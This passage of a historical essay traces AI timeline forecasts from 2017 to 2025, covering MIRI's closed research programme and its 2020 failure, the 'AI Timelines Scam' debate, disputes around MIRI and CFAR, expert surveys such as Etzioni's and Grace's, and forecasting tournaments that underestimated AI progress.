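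Secrecy makes a cascade worse because it hides how many independent judgements lie behind a belief. If ten people each report that serious researchers expect AGI in five years, a listener may think there are ten sources when there are only two. MacAskill's memory of "a couple of" researchers suggests something like this happened with the five-year view. The Oxford exercise gives some evidence that the longer view was better founded. Although its participants shared an office and read the same things, they drew their curves without seeing one another's, and five of the eight still landed between 2032 and 2035.

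People who were there disagree about whether there was a general scare. In 2020 Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier many effective altruists had thought short timelines more likely than not, and that it had been an open question whether to encourage people to take PhDs in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. He said he might be exaggerating. A fellow researcher answered that this mostly didn't match their experience. They remembered a meeting on AI strategy in the winter of 2017–2018 where short timelines weren't especially common, and had never heard anyone say seriously that there was no time for a PhD. The nearest thing they recalled was a joke by Demis Hassabis, who dodged a question about timelines in 2016 by saying there would be time to finish a PhD. Rohin Shah had heard the claim about PhDs, and wondered whether views had differed between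 the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe.

The same researcher did remember one influential safety researcher who gave extremely short timelines in the summer of 2017 and even shorter ones the next year. They also recalled "quite bizarre" deference, in which people around them spent a long time interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. For a while everyone was excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", though nobody could say which people or how short. The researcher thought an online course in machine learning would have been a better use of the time.

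The scare therefore seems to have been intense in some circles, mostly in California, and barely noticeable in others. By 2020 Garfinkel thought that average timelines had lengthened and people were less worried. He was troubled to find little new evidence for the change, apart from AGI not having arrived, and suspected that the community had made a mistake either in 2017 or since. GPT-3 came out in the summer of 2020. A student who wondered whether to bother with a five-year PhD in machine learning, and started one in the autumn of 2017, would have finished in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

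## MIRI's closed research and the strain around it, 2017–2021

In the three years after the scare of 2017, MIRI began a new research programme, stopped publishing most of its results, hired engineers and raised its annual spending about fourfold. Its leaders gave up on the programme at the end of 2020.

### A small shift in dates

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives four main reasons why MIRI's staff had modestly shortened their timelines. AI research was attracting more money and excitement, so it would probably attract more talent. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory openly aimed at AGI. Such groups were showing clearer signs of profit. AlphaGo's success suggested that matching human performance on other tasks might take fewer breakthroughs than MIRI had assumed.

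The first three reasons are about money and ambition. There was also plenty of both in the expert-systems boom of the 1980s, so they were weak evidence that AGI was near. AlphaGo was better evidence because it was at least a technical result.

MIRI concluded that if time was short, fewer important newcomers would enter the field, so its relations with the existing laboratories mattered more. This has aged badly, since Anthropic, an important newcomer, did not yet exist. MIRI also concluded that AGI would then be more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day, which affected what was worth studying. That view has aged well, but MIRI's new programme soon went in another direction.

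That December, MIRI (2017) explained how it hoped its research would help. It reasoned backwards from a good outcome:

1. Humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what it wants from the long-term future.
2. To get one, somebody must first end the immediate danger from AGI.
3. The likeliest tool for this is an early AGI that safely does a few limited engineering tasks.
4. Its builders need a long enough lead over their rivals to spend time on safety, and a detailed understanding of how their system solves problems.
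5. To understand it that well, they must choose a kind of AI that people can understand.

MIRI worked on the fifth step and believed that no existing project met all the conditions in the fourth. The plan would therefore work only if MIRI developed a theory and a leading laboratory adopted it before anybody built AGI by an easier route. This was less likely if AGI came sooner.

### Nondisclosed by default

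In 2017, MIRI kept its new research private as an experiment. In November 2018, Nate Soares (2018), who ran MIRI, announced in *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" from then on. Several colleagues helped him write the post. Results would stay private unless staff decided to publish them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares called the aim of the research "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians were in 1700. By twenty he could think clearly about it, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts. He thought people were still that confused about ideas such as "optimisation", and that nobody could safely aim a powerful AI at a goal until its builders had cleared up the confusion.

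MIRI had been trying to resolve this confusion with mathematics, and now wanted to write software as well. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. Soares believed that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align. People had to be able to see what the replacement was doing, even if it was slower or harder to use than gradient descent.

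He gave several reasons for keeping the work private:

- **Speed.** MIRI was "in a hurry", and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. Soares compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.
- **Danger.** A better understanding of AI might help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries carry no such risk. For example, interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors but makes no calculation faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the development of machine learning, and nobody could tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.
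- **Freedom to think.** Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet assessed. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, they reported that they could think more freely.
- **Keeping options open.** MIRI could decide later what to publish and to whom.

Soares acknowledged that closed research would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and judge researchers, and for donors to tell whether its work deserved support. MIRI would also get less outside criticism and give less help to others working on the same problems. He thought MIRI could make up for some of the damage to recruitment but would have to accept most of the other drawbacks in full.

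The second reason, fear of speeding up AI, is weaker on a short timeline. Soares pointed out that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence how anybody built it, so publishing them would do less harm. But he wrote that MIRI's staff disagreed considerably about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. This reason was therefore partly a precaution in case AGI was further off. His wish to save time and let researchers think freely did fit a short timeline.

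The case for letting researchers think freely rests on their own reports. People may well have more ideas when they work in private, but that doesn't show that the ideas are better. This mattered a great deal at MIRI because Soares conceded that the group still had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. Outside critics would have been useful for testing those arguments.

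The longest defence that Soares quoted came from Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member. She wrote that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" without the concept of deconfusion, but that with it, she thought MIRI was working directly on the critical problem and had a fighting chance.

### Hiring in a hurry

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers in two years, most of them software engineers. Soares wanted people as good as Google's best programmers but did not require a doctorate or research experience. He promised to meet most salary demands and said MIRI placed a high value on weekends, holidays and avoiding burnout. He also warned that working there was "a pretty terrible deal" for anyone who only wanted a job.

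MIRI recruited mainly through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a four-and-a-half-day workshop it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the two organisations held eight of these all-expenses-paid workshops in 2018. One participant joined MIRI full-time, four took internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI also hosted nine interns, gave two people grants to retrain, and spent about $300,000 on a new office.

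By December 2019, MIRI (2019) had added eight researchers in two years and expected a ninth in February, so it very nearly reached its goal. Spending grew much faster than planned:

| Year | MIRI's earlier estimate | What it spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million | about $2 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | at least $5.4 million |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million | about $7.7 million |

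MIRI could afford this largely because of luck. It raised more than twice as much in 2017 as in 2016, and 42 per cent of the 2017 total came in cryptocurrency, near the top of that year's boom. Open Philanthropy's grants also kept growing after MIRI stopped publishing most of its work. Soares had expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, but it became easier even though donors could see less of the work they were funding.

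MIRI still published some mathematics. Scott Garrabrant, who led that side of the research, had predicted how much progress the public work of 2018 would show in five areas. The work fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. Outsiders had no better measure of MIRI's overall progress, but MIRI cautioned that these scores were not a good one, because more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected.

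### "Largely failed"

In 2018 MIRI described progress on the new programme as steady and significant, though slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it still saw steady progress, but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

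Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He said MIRI stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how difficult he thought alignment was. The prospect of AGI arriving soon had also helped to start the programme, and MIRI might have continued it if it had expected to have fifty years.

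Some of the staff left. Others tried to rescue parts of the programme or moved to different experiments, and the leadership looked for a new plan. The public work MIRI found most interesting that year had come from outside the closed programme. Garrabrant had developed a way of describing agents that have no fixed boundary with their surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had studied how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered.

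MIRI deserves credit for admitting failure after less than four years, since organisations often continue unsuccessful projects for much longer. But the admission was of little use to anyone else, because Soares did not describe what the engineers had built or where they had got stuck. When a public project fails, other researchers at least learn what not to try. MIRI spent at least $16 million between 2018 and 2020 on all its activities, not just the closed research, and outsiders can't tell what that research produced.

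The forecast behind the programme was cautious and has held up, but the choice of project is harder to defend. In 2017 MIRI concluded that a shorter timeline made AGI more likely to resemble existing machine learning. It then put much of its effort into finding a substitute for gradient descent, the method machine learning depended on. This was consistent with its leaders' view that systems trained by gradient descent would be impossible to align in practice. But a new foundation for AI takes a very long time to build, and the large laboratories were going to keep developing machine learning in the meantime.

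### From closed research to public warning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its pessimistic views. It also scaled back its research ambitions, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). The release of ChatGPT then led MIRI to change its strategy. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI (2024) now thought it very unlikely that researchers would learn to align smarter-than-human AI in time, and wanted governments to agree to stop its development.

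This nearly reversed MIRI's position in 2018, when Soares had insisted that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone and that too much of the field's effort was already going into outreach. Since then, some of the staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI predicted. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, MIRI said it had become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments.

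One of Bourgon's colleagues at MIRI disagreed, writing in a note on the announcement that MIRI's greater strength was still research and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and laboratories would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed in the opposite direction. They believed that people should not attempt alignment at all until they had made themselves more intelligent. Wei Dai had urged something similar on Yudkowsky twenty years earlier.

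The same announcement gives rare figures on AGI timelines at MIRI, from a poll of most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023. The median forecast was nine years away, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

MIRI has since written little about the closed years. Bourgon quoted the 2020 verdict and described the programme as engineering-heavy. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) covered the years from 2000 to about 2022 in one sentence about technical research. MIRI did not assess in either place whether the secrecy had been worthwhile.

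The new strategy has been much more visible. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list in 2025, and MIRI reports that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the organization's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million.

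The stronger criticism of MIRI in these years is that it stopped explaining itself to other researchers, who might have told it sooner that the programme was not working. The criticism that it should have gone to the public in 2017 is weaker. MIRI attributes much of the change in public attitudes to ChatGPT, and the same book might have found few readers five years earlier.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

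In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". It begins with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within twenty years. The organisation kept many of its reasons secret because revealing them might help somebody build AGI even sooner. A colleague she told about this called it "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it.

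Taylor's first argument was that people who promise quick results attract more funding, and that a project to build or control AGI looks more valuable if AGI is near. Her example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union backed the resulting Human Brain Project with €1.3 billion, by her figure, but nobody has simulated a human brain.

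Fear of a rival can have the same effect. When Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982, some American computer scientists apparently exaggerated the threat to get more funding from their own government. Taylor heard something similar in conversations about AI risk, where people argued that others would soon build AGI carelessly, so the careful people had to build it first and discuss their plans in private. Roughly the same reasoning had led to the founding of OpenAI.

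She also thought the field punished its critics. Hubert Dreyfus recalled that in the 1960s those working on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that deep learning was bad at reasoning, researchers answered that everybody already knew this, or that he had no solution of his own. Taylor objected that if critics may speak only when they have another way to build AGI, nobody can ever say that AGI is far away. She added that a respected person in AI safety had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments at all, in case it helped someone build AGI.

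Taylor thought that most of the people involved were deceiving themselves, not consciously lying, and that they were passing on a false belief to others who had no way to check it. She did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than twenty years off.

Readers on LessWrong raised several objections:

- **The wrong culprits.** One said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of those Taylor criticised were professors. Another reader answered that nonprofits and universities also gain when people believe a new technology is dangerous, because they sell advice about it.
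- **"Scam" implies fraud.** If Taylor meant honest people with unconscious biases, critics thought she should not have used a word that suggests crooks. Taylor replied that a pyramid scheme works in the same way whether or not the person running it knows what it is.
- **Bias runs both ways.** Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, had all said in public that AGI was far off. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding had good reason to sound cautious, so somebody could have written an equally persuasive essay about a long-timelines scam.
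- **Urgency can look like belief.** People who sensibly prepare mostly for an early date, as Open Philanthropy's defenders said it did, can seem more convinced of that date than they are.

The third objection weakens her argument about critics the most. Dreyfus's colleagues attacked him because they thought AGI was near. Several readers pointed out that Marcus's opponents were annoyed for almost the opposite reason, because they thought he was refuting a claim that no serious researcher made. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she had quoted, told her she had taken his remark slightly out of context, and she added a correction.

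A motive for believing something doesn't show that the belief is false. If people have a financial reason to give early dates, an onlooker should trust their word less but still has to look at the evidence. Taylor's readers tried to do that with a rough calculation of hers, and one found that her doubts about short timelines depended mainly on a single guess. She was 99 per cent sure that training a human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero had needed games of Go. The reader put the chance at about 50 per cent and could not see why she was so confident.

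Taylor's argument about secrecy was stronger. Some readers compared AGI to the atomic bomb, where even discussing whether it was possible could have helped an enemy. But one of them suggested that people could publish a probability for each date, say roughly how much of it depended on technical ideas they would not share, and explain the rest. That would reveal very little about how to build AGI, while letting others see how much they were being asked to take on trust. Few people with private timelines seem to have done this.

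MIRI had partly met this standard. In 2017 it published its main reasons for expecting AGI sooner, and the secrecy it announced in 2018 covered its research results. But nobody could check the much shorter timelines that people around it had heard privately. MIRI's finances don't fit Taylor's account very well either, since the jump in donations owed a lot to the price of cryptocurrency.

Events since 2019 have favoured the people Taylor doubted. One sceptic from the original discussion returned six years later to say that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction, because AI in 2019 was "drastically 'underrated'". AGI has still not arrived, and Taylor's twenty-year window runs until 2039. Her essay's lasting point is that people who ask others to change their lives should show as much of their reasoning as they safely can.

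### The Center for Applied Rationality

A former staff member recalled that from 2014 to 2016 CFAR, which taught rationality, mostly ran workshops and similar programmes, including one that trained summer fellows for MIRI. Over the next few years AI risk took up much more of its work. In a 2021 discussion, one participant estimated that CFAR was about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI. Someone from CFAR replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was.

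The two organisations shared people as well as workshops. Salamon was president of CFAR, sat on MIRI's board and helped run MIRI's recruiting events. A programmer who came to a workshop to learn about reasoning might hear from the same people, within a few days, that AI could soon threaten everyone's life and that MIRI was hiring. MIRI was open about this and said it also wanted participants to think for themselves about how to contribute. But it is harder to weigh an alarming argument calmly when the people teaching you to reason believe it and may offer you a job.

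Salamon herself wrote an essay in 2020 about how ideas concerning AI risk could disorient the people who took them in.

### Accounts of distress

In October 2021, Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), an account of her years there. She said she had written little about them before, largely because she was afraid, and that another person's account of a different organisation had made it easier. In comments, she called herself a "dissident" of 2017 who had tried, in a confused and fearful way, to share criticisms and gather a splinter group. She also doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but said disillusionment might have affected her judgement.

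A reply giving the perspective of Taylor's former employer expressed sorrow that her time at MIRI had ended badly and accepted that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. The dispute was mostly about what had caused those experiences. The blogger Scott Alexander commented that she had left out something important, the influence of another person, to which he attributed her mental health problems. Several readers, including Yudkowsky, thought the omission serious enough to mislead. Taylor answered in a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards*, whose title refers to information that can do harm. She noted that her first essay's score from readers had fallen from over 200 to 61 after Alexander's comment, which had reached 382. The votes indicate whom readers believed, but most of those readers had no direct knowledge of what had happened.

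People who had worked at CFAR disagreed just as sharply. An anonymous contributor described a team that felt alienated from the rest of society and looked down on outsiders. One former staff member replied that "zero percent" of this matched their own experience, and that they had made more friends outside the community while working there. Another thought that many of the anonymous claims had a grain of truth but that several were flatly false. Both sides may be describing their own time accurately, because the staff changed over the years and people had different social circles. Others pointed out that MIRI, CFAR and the community around them were separate, and that complaints about one were often attached to another.

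These accounts are good evidence that some people suffered and that some were afraid to say so, but only weak evidence that short timelines were the cause. The people concerned also lived with secrecy, disputes with colleagues, a social life that overlapped with work, and the belief that AI might kill everyone, which is frightening whether one expects it in ten years or forty. They wrote several years after the events, and people who had an uneventful time had less reason to write. Nobody seems to have tried to isolate the effect of short timelines by comparing them with people who expected AGI just as soon but worked in more open places, or who worked under similar secrecy but expected AGI much later.

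## Those who saw no hurry, 2015–2022

Most AI researchers felt none of MIRI's urgency. In February 2015, a month after the Puerto Rico conference, a reporter asked Andrew Ng about warnings from people like Musk and Stephen Hawking. Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't try to stop AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him making the same comparison a year later.

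Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or even thousands of years. He also said he didn't know how anyone could usefully work on the problem so early. That is a separate claim, and it could be true even if the danger were much nearer.

When the reporter asked about the next forty years, Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He cited translation programs, which had by then been trained on nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was right that people learn differently from machines, and they still need far less text. But machines could catch up without learning as people do. The transformer arrived two years later, and models trained on even more text now translate well.

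Ng did worry that machines would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. Others shared his view that dangerous AI was distant. Muehlhauser answered a series of public sceptics on his blog, and listed timelines among his disagreements with the economist Alex Tabarrok and the AI researchers Jeff Hawkins and Yann LeCun.

Stuart Russell replied to such arguments in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an extract from it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Settlers would need air as soon as they landed, generations before overpopulation could become a problem.

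### Eighty replies to one question

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wanted evidence from leading researchers. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) describes the poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf. It asked when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows replied:

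| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

They included Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig, according to Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

Etzioni objected to Bostrom's reliance on an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. The combined answers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Walsh points out that 72 of the 170 people who answered had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. That is a fair criticism of the 2040 date, although even the most-cited group put even odds at 2050.

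Etzioni went further, calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluding that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni's poll had never asked experts about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was still worried. He and Dafoe argued that dismissing a risk because it was decades away would also mean ignoring climate change.

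They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a confident dismissal can quickly prove wrong, but it's a single case, and many dismissed ideas have stayed impossible.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his data. He told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over fifty or a hundred years, but that it wasn't urgent.

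The fellows' forecasts have so far done better than Etzioni's conclusion. The ten years ended in March 2026 without superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, as all eighty had expected. The forecast of "more than 25 years" can't be confirmed before 2041, but it would be proved wrong if somebody built a superintelligence sooner.

In 2020 Etzioni proposed watching for warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists them: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. He expected ample time to prepare after one appeared. But programs had learned to solve most Winograd schemas by 2019, and nobody treated that as a warning.

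### One survey, several dates

The survey that Yudkowsky mocked in his fire alarm essay is a fuller record of what the field believed. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about a fifth replied. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061, and a 10 per cent chance that this would happen within nine years.

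Yudkowsky had pointed to the much later date respondents gave for automating every occupation, but subtler changes in wording also affected the answers. Levermore (2023) quotes an example in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The median answer was 40 years when respondents were asked when the chance would reach 50 per cent, but 30 per cent when they were asked for the chance within 40 years.

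The forecasts also depend on how the answers are averaged. Grace and colleagues calculated that respondents gave even odds of AI outplaying professionals at all Atari games by early 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) combined the 2016 answers differently and got late 2033.

Respondents also disagreed widely. Those with first degrees from Asian universities expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, and those with North American degrees in 74. Scott Alexander noted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that several respondents were practically certain of such AI by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20 per cent or less by 2100. It was therefore fairer to say that the experts didn't know when such AI would arrive, and as a group didn't rule out the next ten years, than to say that they predicted 2061.

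### Early essays and late laundry

Grace's team also asked when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks, and enough of those dates have passed to show some of what the field got wrong:

| Task | Even odds in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat top players at poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | About 2021 |
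| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | By 2023 |

In February 2023 Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had become feasible, while the respondents' probabilities implied about nine. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. A Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If every forecast timeline had been 1.5 times as long, or shorter by the same factor, the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27.

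Overall, the researchers' forecasts for these tasks did not lean early or late. They expected progress on text and code later than it came, and progress on games and robots too soon. Levermore warned that some of his judgements were subjective and that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty. Zhang and colleagues, using a stricter test and a shorter list of tasks, counted only two achieved by the start of 2022, whereas the forecasts implied almost four.

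The errors about language and code mattered more, though, because these turned out to be the route to more general AI. A forecaster who expected AI to do laundry sooner than it did and write essays later than it did had misjudged the part of the field that was about to advance rapidly.

Zhang's team repeated the survey with 296 researchers in late 2019. The new group gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 tasks. The date for writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam, a hard university mathematics contest, moved 29 years earlier. But the date for human-level AI hardly changed, going from 2058 to 2060 when Zhang's team calculated both in the same way. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, but chance could explain a change of that size in so small a group.

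It is odd to expect AI to write novels 25 years sooner without also expecting human-level AI sooner. A researcher could argue that the slowest tasks determine the final date, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's dates for the tasks and their date for human-level AI, which suggests that many respondents hadn't worked out one from the other. Being close to the research didn't help much with timing either. In late 2019, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed at Atari by 2024, and DeepMind announced that it had done so about five months after the survey.

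### A two per cent chance of a gold medal

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included both subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive argument, so participants had more reason to think carefully than the average survey respondent.

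By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The other AI benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

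| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four results depend on the same advance in language models, so they are closer to one large miss by the superforecasters than to four. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to one. Even as a single miss, it was a bad one for people who specialise in estimating probabilities.

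The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. A general distrust of new technology can't explain this, because both groups were far too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the subjects, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

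The institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, and found correlations close to zero, so the short-run results do not vindicate the people who were alarmed. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

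### How the medians moved

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in the summer of 2022, and *Timeline of AI timelines* records 738 responses. The next round, in 2023, was much larger, with 2,778 respondents, and it followed the release of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the even-odds date came forward by thirteen years in that one year:

| Survey | What machines must do | Even odds by |
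|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

The 2023 respondents also gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but wrote on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025 that the results were still to come. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say is imminent.

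Any of these dates may still prove right. In 2016, researchers put the chance of machines surpassing people at every task by 2025 at 10 per cent, and the fact that it didn't happen is consistent with that forecast. But the later date moved by thirteen years in a single year, which shows that it had little basis to begin with. ChatGPT was built on methods these researchers already knew, and some of them had been working on the same kind of model.

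### Was it reasonable to wait?

Ng's inaction followed from his belief that the danger was centuries away, since hardly anyone should work on a problem that distant. The researchers who answered Grace's survey had a weaker case for waiting. Seventy per cent agreed that Russell's argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Yet 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable.

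Alexander compared them to people who agree that the poor need food more than the rich need luxuries, and then keep buying luxuries. More charitably, they may have accepted that the danger was real but doubted that anybody could study it before the machines existed, as Ng did and as Legg had when he co-founded DeepMind. But a third of the respondents said they had thought little or very little about when such AI would come, so it is hard to believe that all of them had carefully decided to wait.

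People could doubt that advanced AI was near and still support preparing for it. Russell set up CHAI, his safety centre at Berkeley, despite his answer to Etzioni's poll. Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, listed eminent researchers who took the danger seriously. Even in Grace's survey, 48 per cent wanted society to give safety research higher priority, and by 2022 that had risen to 69 per cent. The sceptics' worst mistake was to assume that a distant danger was not yet worth anyone's time.

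### What was missing when the systems came

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no government had an institute for testing advanced AI models. Britain announced one a year later. The European Commission's draft AI law of 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them halfway through the legislative process. Anthropic published the first company policy that tied safety measures to a model's tested abilities in September 2023. Researchers had, and still have, no dependable way to identify a model's goals from its inner workings.

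People often came to believe in the urgency late, too. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was thirty to fifty years away or more, but that he no longer thought so. He was 75 and had just left Google so he could speak freely about the danger.

It is much harder to show that earlier belief would have filled these gaps, because the people who did believe had mixed results. MIRI's closed research largely failed, and training AI from human judgements made models easier to sell as well as safer. No amount of concern in 2016 could have safely produced the advanced models that safety researchers now experiment on. Wider belief might also have drawn more money into building AGI, as it did at DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody has measured how much the sceptics slowed the race to build AGI by telling students and investors that it was out of reach.

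Rules written early could easily have targeted the wrong thing. In 2016 the most alarming AI programs played Go, and even the EU's draft AI Act, published nineteen months before ChatGPT, was written without such systems in mind.

The most likely loss is in trained people and in public bodies that can examine whatever the laboratories produce. Neither depends much on guessing how future systems will be designed. Even students who started training during the scare of 2017 could have finished before ChatGPT appeared. Public bodies were harder to set up because researchers alone couldn't persuade governments, and it took ChatGPT to persuade them. A testing institute founded in 2018 would have had little to test at first, but its staff would have had about five years' practice by the time GPT-4 came out.

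## What false alarms cost in credibility

The sceptics' mistake left people unprepared, but sounding the alarm too early may do a different kind of harm. When a warning fails, people may respond less to the next one, even if it is true. Critics call this *crying wolf*. Critics who accuse the AI safety community of this are making three claims: some of its members gave specific warnings that failed, outsiders noticed, and those outsiders now trust the community less.

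New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said while moderating a panel on AI in December 2024 that people were starting to discount predictions of disaster because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

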